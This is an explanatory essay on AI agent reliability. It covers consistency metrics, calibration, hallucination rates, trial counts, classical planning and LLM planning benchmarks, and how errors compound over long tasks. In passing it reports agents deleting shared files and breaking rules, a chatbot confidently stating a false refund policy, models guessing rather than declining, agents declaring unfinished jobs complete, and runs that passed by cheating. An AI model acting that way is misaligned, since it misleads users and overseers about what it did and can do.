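The erratic agent looks nearly perfect by pass@8. That is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result, as when a program has to pass a set of tests, because the user can keep one of the eight attempts that works. If nobody checks the results, pass^8 matters more. A user who has learned which tasks the steady agent fails can do those another way and leave the agent to do the rest unchecked. The user can't do this with the erratic agent, because it may fail any task on any attempt.

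A user with a fixed routine can soon learn which tasks the steady agent fails by trying each one a few times. But when the user hands over an unfamiliar kind of task, both agents have the same one-in-five chance of failing, as far as the user can tell. To predict failures on arbitrary tasks, the user needs either a rule that extends to new tasks, such as "it can't read handwriting", or a warning from the agent itself.

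Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from tau-bench, which tests agents on conversations with simulated customers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always failed on the same tasks and succeeded on the rest, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. So GPT-4o performed consistently on some tasks but not on many others.

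### Four parts of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will face or what conditions it will work under. To find a working substitute, they surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling, and found four concerns common to all of them: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1.

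- Consistency of outcome is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent above scores 0.36 and the steady one scores 1.
- Robustness is the success rate under some disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate, with a ceiling of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
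- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence in a result and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians call the average itself a Brier score.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of those violations. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

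Other measures of consistency track whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. A data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if it gets the right answer both times.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but excludes safety. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, with the worst severity each time, would still score 0.99 for safety, and averaging that with the other scores would make the problem even harder to see. Success rates also don't show how severe an agent's failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently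 deleted documents from a shared drive.

### How fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from tau-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

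Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero where the model allowed it. They also ran the tasks with deliberate disturbances. Tools failed with a probability of 20%, data arrived in changed formats, and another model reworded each instruction in five ways without altering its meaning. Afterwards, the agents rated their own confidence, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

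Reliability improved much less over the two years than success rates did. The overall reliability score rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had completed on another run. They mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order, which suggests their plans were less stable than their choice of tools.

With only five runs, the consistency formula overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A task on which the agent really succeeds half the time should score 0, but chance streaks of successes or failures raise its expected score to 0.2. Erratic agents' true consistency was therefore probably even lower than the study's figures.

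Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Part of the reason may be that a weak model fails the same hard tasks every time, and the formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success.

Agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many had trouble with reworded requests. A customer who asks to "end my plan" should get the same service as one who asks to cancel a subscription, but some models didn't reliably provide it. The newest models did markedly better on safety. They broke rules less often, and most violations were minor, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

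This evidence is narrow. The study used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so the same models might give different results with other software around them. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. Each of the 26 tau-bench tasks accounts for almost 4% of a score. Setting the temperature to zero removes a source of variation that many agents have in ordinary use, so the consistency figures may be too high for them. The study covers accidents and ordinary variation, not attackers. It predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026, so it is better evidence of how slowly reliability had been improving than of how reliable models are now.

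### Does enough capability make reliability automatic?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study as long as agents fall short of perfect accuracy. An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully state 100% confidence in everything it did. But among agents that sometimes fail, one may fail on an identifiable set of tasks, which its developers can investigate, while another with the same success rate fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks, so that even more capable models will stay short of perfection.

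Their answer works well for agents that succeed 60% or 80% of the time. But consistency stops being a separate problem some way before an agent becomes perfect. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 0.92, however its failures are distributed across tasks, and one that averages 99.9% must have at least 0.99. The point about harder benchmarks also matters less for a definition of AGI, which fixes its range of tasks. A system can become nearly perfect on that range while researchers keep inventing harder tasks outside it.

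Even so, a high average success rate doesn't establish that an agent is robust or safe. An agent may succeed on 99% of neatly worded instructions and do worse on the instructions people actually give. The average also doesn't distinguish between failures that misfile documents and failures that delete them.

### Knowing when one is wrong

An erratic agent is far more useful if it can tell which of its results are doubtful, because the user can then check those and accept the rest. To do this, the agent must be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its record, so that 80% of the results it is 80% sure of are right. It must also discriminate well, meaning that it is more confident about its successes than about its failures.

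Calibration alone doesn't help much. Take two agents that both succeed on 70% of tasks. One says "70% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user learns nothing about which results to check. The other says "95%" when it has succeeded and "30%" when it has failed. The predictability formula gives the uninformative agent 0.79 and the informative one 0.97. (The measure isn't fully independent of capability, because an agent that always succeeds could say "100%" every time and score 1.)

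Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on open-ended tasks, an agent may have a fair idea of how often it fails without knowing which tasks it fails.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot gave no sign of doubt, so the customer had no reason to check its answer.

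Current models differ enormously in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and engineering. A model can answer or decline. The firm takes all the questions that a model didn't get right and works out the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

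guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, had the lowest rates, about 4%. The effort setting may matter, since *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives 11% for Carbon at its October launch.

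These rates can change a lot between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which replaced it as OpenAI's top model. The firm has since replaced some of the questions, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't by itself show that the newer model is worse.

A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions and a guessing rate of around 57%. A hypothetical cautious model that knew only 40 answers in 100 and guessed at a rate of 4% would get just two or three wrong, but it would decline almost 58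 questions or answer them only in part.

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(L + 1). When L is 1, as in the net score, that threshold is 50%. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold rises to 90%.

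Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system should count as reliable when it notices that its reasoning lacks support and stops or asks a person. That is sensible, but a system that declines every task would meet a definition that counts only unflagged failures. The definition must also require the system to complete most of the tasks.

### How many trials does a reliability claim need?

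Suppose a developer claims that a system fails on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of n independent trials without a single failure would be (1 − f)^n. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(0.999)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

For small failure rates, n is close to 3 divided by f.

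| Claim: the system fails on fewer than | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 29 |
| 1 task in 100 | 299 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Showing that a system fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one fails. At one day per result, 3,000 trials would take one expert about twelve years to mark.

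The trials also have to resemble the tasks the system will face, and repeated runs don't count as new tasks. An agent that completed all 165 GAIA tasks on all five runs would have 825 successes, but evidence from only 165 tasks about how it handles a new one. That would rule out a failure rate above about 1.8%, and only for tasks like those in GAIA. The problem is worse for arbitrary tasks, because nobody knows what a fair sample of them looks like. The judge described earlier, who sets unforeseen tasks after the developers have frozen the system, could supply varied trials, but the results would be evidence only about the kinds of task the judge thought of.

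Pan and colleagues add that this kind of evidence applies only to the configuration tested. A change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it draws on may invalidate the evidence, so developers have to retest whatever the change affects. When companies release new models every few weeks, a model can be out of date before developers finish 3,000 difficult trials.

### Aeroplanes and office workers

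Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 34 years to log those hours.

Engineers therefore don't rely on testing alone. They require flight software to respond the same way every time, test sensors in extreme heat and vibration, and analyse how each part can fail. Nuclear engineers likewise model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability and consequences of each. These methods depend on knowing how the system works. A task-based definition deliberately ignores inner workings, so people applying it can confirm only failure rates high enough to measure in trials. The definition may include a limit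 of one catastrophe in a billion hours, but task performance alone cannot show that a system meets it.

These fields also set different limits for different harms. Aviation classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and requires the more severe ones to be rarer.

People doing ordinary work fall far short of such figures. J. C. Williams's HEART method, which safety engineers have used since the 1980s to estimate human error, starts from about 1 error in 50 for quick, routine, well-practised tasks and about 1 in 6 for complex tasks that demand a lot of understanding and skill. For highly practised work by motivated experts with time to correct themselves, it starts from 1 in 2,500. Analysts adjust these values for conditions such as time pressure, and the values are not measurements of any particular office. But careful people do make mistakes at rates like these. The people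 who built tau-bench, for example, missed errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

Offices function despite workers' mistakes because colleagues review each other's work, large payments need two signatures, and most mistakes are found before they do much damage. A fair comparison between an AI system and a worker should therefore include the usual checks on each. An AI system that errs once in 50 tasks may be as reliable as the worker but less reliable than the worker's department.

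### Writing the reliability clause

The acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of checking a result, c, and the loss from an uncaught failure, L. Checking every result costs c per result, while checking none costs f × L per result on average, where f is the failure rate. If checks catch every failure and repairs cost little, it makes sense to stop checking once f falls below c/L.

For a routine email, reading the draft might cost 50 cents and a bad one might do $10 of damage. The threshold failure rate is then 1 in 20, which 59 clean trials are enough to support. For a bank transfer, a check might cost $5 and a mistake $50,000, so the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and takes about 30,000 clean trials to support. When checking costs almost nothing, as with a proof that a computer can verify, even a system that usually fails can be useful, and pass@k is the better measure. Rabanser and colleagues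 similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works autonomously.

No single percentage suits a definition that covers both emails and bank transfers. 99% would be needlessly strict for many tasks and reckless for others. A workable clause could borrow aviation's approach and set a limit for each level of harm:

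*Given a task from the stated range, in any reasonable wording and under ordinary working conditions, the system completes it correctly at least as often as a trained person would. When it fails, it usually gives a warning before anyone relies on the result. Unflagged failures stay below 1 in 20 where the harm is trivial, 1 in 1,000 where it is costly, and 1 in 100,000 where it is grave or irreversible.*

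The exact figures are debatable, and they apply to whole tasks, so each step of a long task must be far more reliable. Confirming the strictest limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which isn't feasible for most kinds of work. Until developers can show in some other way that a system meets that limit, a person has to approve serious or irreversible actions. A system that still needs this approval can be generally competent, but nobody can yet rely on it for every task in its range.

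## How much planning do arbitrary tasks require?

Completing a task involves planning, which is deciding what to do, and execution, which is doing it. A system can fail at either. The mathematical theory of planning limits what a definition of general intelligence can reasonably demand.

### What is a planning problem?

A planning problem has four parts:

- The states are all the ways the world could be.
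- The actions are the ways to change it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects.
- The starting point is one of the states.
- The goal is a set of conditions that the final state must meet.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting point to the goal, in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. In classical planning, the planner knows the starting point and every action has one known outcome.

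A textbook example uses three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move a block with nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another such block. The three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, or states.

Working on one half of the goal at a time goes wrong. Someone who first gets A onto B then has to take it off again to put B on C. Someone who first puts B on C has buried A under both of them. The shortest plan has three moves:

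1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move achieves neither half of the goal, so choosing it requires looking ahead. Carrying out the plan is a separate job, and a robot could fail at either one, by burying A through poor planning or by dropping a block while following the right plan. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, likewise separates planning, which is choosing the steps, from execution, which is running them and recovering when one fails.

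### Can any system plan for everything?

Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements. A world described by n yes-or-no facts can have up to 2^n states, which is about a million for 20 facts and about 10^30 for 100.

In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Planning belongs to this class because a computer can search for a plan by repeated halving. To find out whether the goal can be reached within 2^n steps, it tries each possible halfway state and checks whether each half can be completed within 2^(n−1) steps. It splits those halves in the same way until, after n rounds, each piece is a single action. The computer has to store only about n halfway states at a time,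 although trying all the possibilities can take an enormous amount of time.

"Complete" means that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PSPACE into a planning problem. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore also solve a wide range of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Some plans are also too long to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so 64 discs take about 18 billion billion moves.

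A definition of AGI can therefore sensibly require efficient planning only on the tasks it names, because as far as anyone knows, no person or machine could plan efficiently for every possible problem. A judge avoids this difficulty by setting only tasks that some reference group can do in the time allowed.

But Bylander's result concerns the worst case, and many problems have shortcuts. In block-stacking problems, moving all the blocks onto the table one by one and then building the goal arrangement from the bottom up always works, and takes at most two moves per block. It is also often possible to estimate how hard a problem is without solving it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a decades-old method that ignores anything an action would undo. The simplified problem is much easier to solve, and its solution gives an estimate of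 how many steps the real plan needs. On three types of problem, the estimates put problems in nearly the right order of difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). But these problems were all small enough for the researchers to solve by exhaustive search.

### The dispute over language models

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University became the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, which gives language models classical planning problems in ordinary English. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes one part of it, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of the block-stacking problems but systematically renames the objects and relations. The original Mystery Blocksworld, for example, replaces "pick up" with "attack". Renaming makes no difference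 to a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure of the problem. The language models of the time were unreliable even on the problems with ordinary names, which had at most five blocks, and failed almost completely on the renamed ones.

Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. He argued that they recall and adapt plans from their training data, which works only when the wording is familiar. He also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, while a hard planning problem may need vastly more computation than an easy one. Having models criticise their own plans didn't reliably help, since a model that can't tell good plans from bad can't correct them.

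Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A checker can go through the actions in order, confirm that each is allowed and test whether the goal holds at the end. Kambhampati and colleagues used this in a proposed design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and an outside checker evaluates it. If the plan fails, the checker returns the errors and the model tries again.

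The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each proposal had an independent 30% chance of being valid, 15 rounds would produce a valid plan 99.5% of the time. More rounds wouldn't help if the model had no chance of finding a valid plan. The guarantee also depends on the checker having a correct description of the world. For example, if the description leaves out that a hall closes at ten, the checker will approve a party there that runs until midnight.

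### What newer models can do

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and its results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The largest block problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

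Each model received a formal description of the task, two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and had to write out the whole plan. A separate program then checked every step. The researchers gave the same tasks to three conventional planning programs, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They also made a second version of every task by replacing all the names with random strings.

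| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan by themselves. The argument about fixed computation doesn't apply to these newer models in the same way, because they can write out long reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens.

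However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu, depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini did better on four kinds of problem and worse on the other four. On Childsnack, a problem about making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. The planning programs also run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while the language models need far more computing power and energy. Any valid plan counted as a solution, but conventional programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

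The random names didn't fully hide the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It might have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But with the random names it solved seven fewer tasks both on the four kinds it recognised and on the four it didn't, so recognition probably doesn't explain why it still did so well.

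Renaming the terms in a planning problem still makes some models much worse at solving it. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues gave a language model block problems and renamed a growing share of the terms. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed or impossible actions.

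A system for arbitrary tasks has to be able to plan with unfamiliar terms once someone has explained them, because firms have their own jargon and new fields have terms that aren't in any model's training data. It's less clear that failing to plan with random strings should count against a system, since nobody gives an office assistant instructions in random strings and people would find them confusing too.

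Some planning errors remain even when a model interprets every instruction correctly. *PlanningBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks whose solutions a computer can check, attributes many failures to global inconsistency, meaning that the parts of a plan don't fit together. A conference timetable might satisfy 19 of its 20 constraints but put one speaker in two rooms at once. The benchmark also measures partial success but ranks models by how often they solve the whole problem.

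### What do real tasks add?

Most work, unlike a puzzle, doesn't come with a complete description. Suppose a client asks an assistant to organise a two-day conference for 200 people in May. The client doesn't mention that the hall needs step-free access or that the dates shouldn't clash with a major holiday, but would be annoyed if the assistant missed either requirement. The assistant has to infer these requirements, ask about them or both. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, even though it solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve.

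The assistant also has to find information, such as which halls are free and what they cost. Tests of planning often remove this step. NATURAL PLAN, a benchmark that includes planning trips and scheduling meetings, provides all the flight connections and calendars in the prompt. Having to look for information makes planning harder because the planner has to consider what it doesn't know. Someone who can't see the three blocks in the earlier example might have narrowed the possibilities down to any of the 8,191 non-empty subsets of the 13 arrangements. A good plan also has to include when it is worth looking.

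A plan may also need to change when something unexpected happens. If a speaker cancels, the organiser has to decide whether to replace the speaker or rearrange the day, and which earlier decisions to keep. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job complete. These failures involve memory and execution as well as planning, so a better initial plan wouldn't prevent them all.

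The hardest part of planning may be choosing what is worth doing. A research director can ask for "something useful on battery safety" without knowing which experiment would be useful. A checker then has no fixed goal to test plans against, so LLM-Modulo's guarantee doesn't apply. Developers also have trouble training models for such work, because automatic training methods need a quick way to tell good results from bad ones.

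### METR's tests of judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and included a few tasks that depend on judgment.

In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's staff then scored. This requires planning in the broad sense, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the test could go wrong. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

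In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably took the material from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which it used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It contains 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness and strength, and gave it an overall score.

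One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique almost zero because the premise only states what somebody believes. They gave nearly full marks to another critique, which locates the hidden moral claim in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, wrongly rated the first critique 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for strength.

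One way to score a model is to compare its ranking of the critiques with an expert's. For each pair of critiques of the same argument, the penalty is zero if the model puts them in the expert's order, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two scores. The error for that argument is the average penalty across all pairs. Suppose an expert scores three critiques at 1.0, 0.6 and 0. A model that swaps the top two has an error of 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13, while one that reverses the whole order has an error of 2.0 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

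These results are weaker evidence than the planning scores. Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score largely depends on how much it agrees with one person, though other experts also scored some critiques. The researchers deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for models. On the design task, "useful" is a demanding standard, and a fair comparison would need to show how often trained people meet it. Faisal (2026) also notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

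The results fit other evidence, though. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

### Is planning a separate requirement?

A task-based definition ignores how a system works, so it may seem odd for it to mention planning. A system that successfully organises a whole conference has either planned well enough or managed without planning, and the client has no reason to care which. On this view, success on long tasks already covers whatever planning they require.

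The trouble is that a long task doesn't necessarily require much planning, and a short one may require a lot.

| | Little planning | Much planning |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | Translate a sentence | Choose which of ten studies to fund |
| Many steps | Enter 2,000 invoices | Organise a conference |

A system that enters 2,000 invoices without a mistake has shown excellent execution but almost no planning. The same is partly true of a system that solves the longest block problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the shortcut of putting every block on the table and rebuilding from there. Once it had chosen that strategy, it mostly had to keep track of where hundreds of blocks were.

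Trial and error can also take the place of planning when mistakes are easy to undo. A coding agent can run its program, see which tests fail and try something else, but a conference organiser can't sign contracts with five halls to find out which one works best. Among the puzzles, every move in the block problems can be reversed, while a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 block problems and only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks. Sokoban is also hard for other reasons, and the best planning program solved only 22 of its tasks.

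In its June evaluation, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. But on a more open-ended research task, METR saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Someone who looked only at the software results would have overestimated how well it could direct its own work.

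The definition doesn't need a separate clause about planning. If it covers conferences and research projects, it already requires as much planning as they do. But the tests need to treat planning separately, because a high score on long tasks is evidence of planning only if those tasks can't be done without it. The tests should include tasks with irreversible early choices, tasks with incomplete instructions, and tasks where the system has to decide what is worth doing. When a system fails one of these tasks, testers can check whether planning was to blame by giving it a good plan and seeing whether it can carry that out.

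## What happens to reliability when a task has many steps?

A system with a good plan can still fail, because it has to carry out every step. Suppose it does each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing N steps is then

p^N

and the length it can complete with probability s is

N = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At a per-step accuracy of 99%, an even chance of success runs out at ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 69 steps.

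| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | None |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Yann LeCun used this arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. They produce text one token at a time, each token might be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

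Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the opposite lesson from the same formula, that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the achievable task ten times longer. To double the task length from 64 steps to 128 with a 50% chance of success, a model has to improve only from 98.9% to 99.5% per step, and to double it from 512 to 1,024, only from 99.86% to 99.93%. On a benchmark of single steps, progress would appear to almost stop while the achievable task length kept doubling.

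These gains are small in percentage points but large as reductions in the rate of mistakes. Completing a task ten times as long with the same reliability always requires a tenfold cut in that rate, and the formula doesn't show whether developers can keep making such cuts. LeCun's pessimism also depends on the assumption that mistakes can't be corrected. An agent may be able to notice and fix its mistakes, as a writer does when crossing out a wrong sentence.

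If a system could not recover from mistakes, it would need very high accuracy at each step to meet a definition of general intelligence. The reliability clause proposed earlier limits unflagged failures to 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 whole tasks, depending on how much harm a failure would cause. In a 500-step task with no recovery, the system would have to fail on fewer than about 1 step in 10,000, 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 50 million, respectively.

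### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that tests execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers chose the words and supplied the dictionary, the model didn't need to plan or draw on outside knowledge.

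They tested this on seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, so its average accuracy over those turns was below about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

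Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With every past answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further when they planted wrong answers in the record, and it kept dropping as they added more. They call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Larger models were no less prone to it. People usually get better at a repetitive job as they go.

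Models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this problem, and they could also do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, failed at even four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

The experiment tested models from 2025 on sums that any agent with a calculator would use it to do. A running total is also unusually sensitive to mistakes, because an early one carries into every later total. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have the right plan and still fail, and that per-step accuracy need not be constant, but it says little about how often agents fail at real work.

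### Measuring length in human time

Step counts are hard to compare outside such experiments. One agent may fix a bug in two actions and another in twenty, and the same number of steps can be easy in one setting and hard in another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports that agents controlling a body can fail abruptly after a few actions, while web-browsing agents handle a similar number well.

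METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
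3. Each model, inside a scaffold, makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

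A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks doesn't produce a longer horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's professionals are new to each project, so its two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code might need much less time.

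### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked for a pattern in METR's first results, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues had published earlier that year. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute the work would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life.

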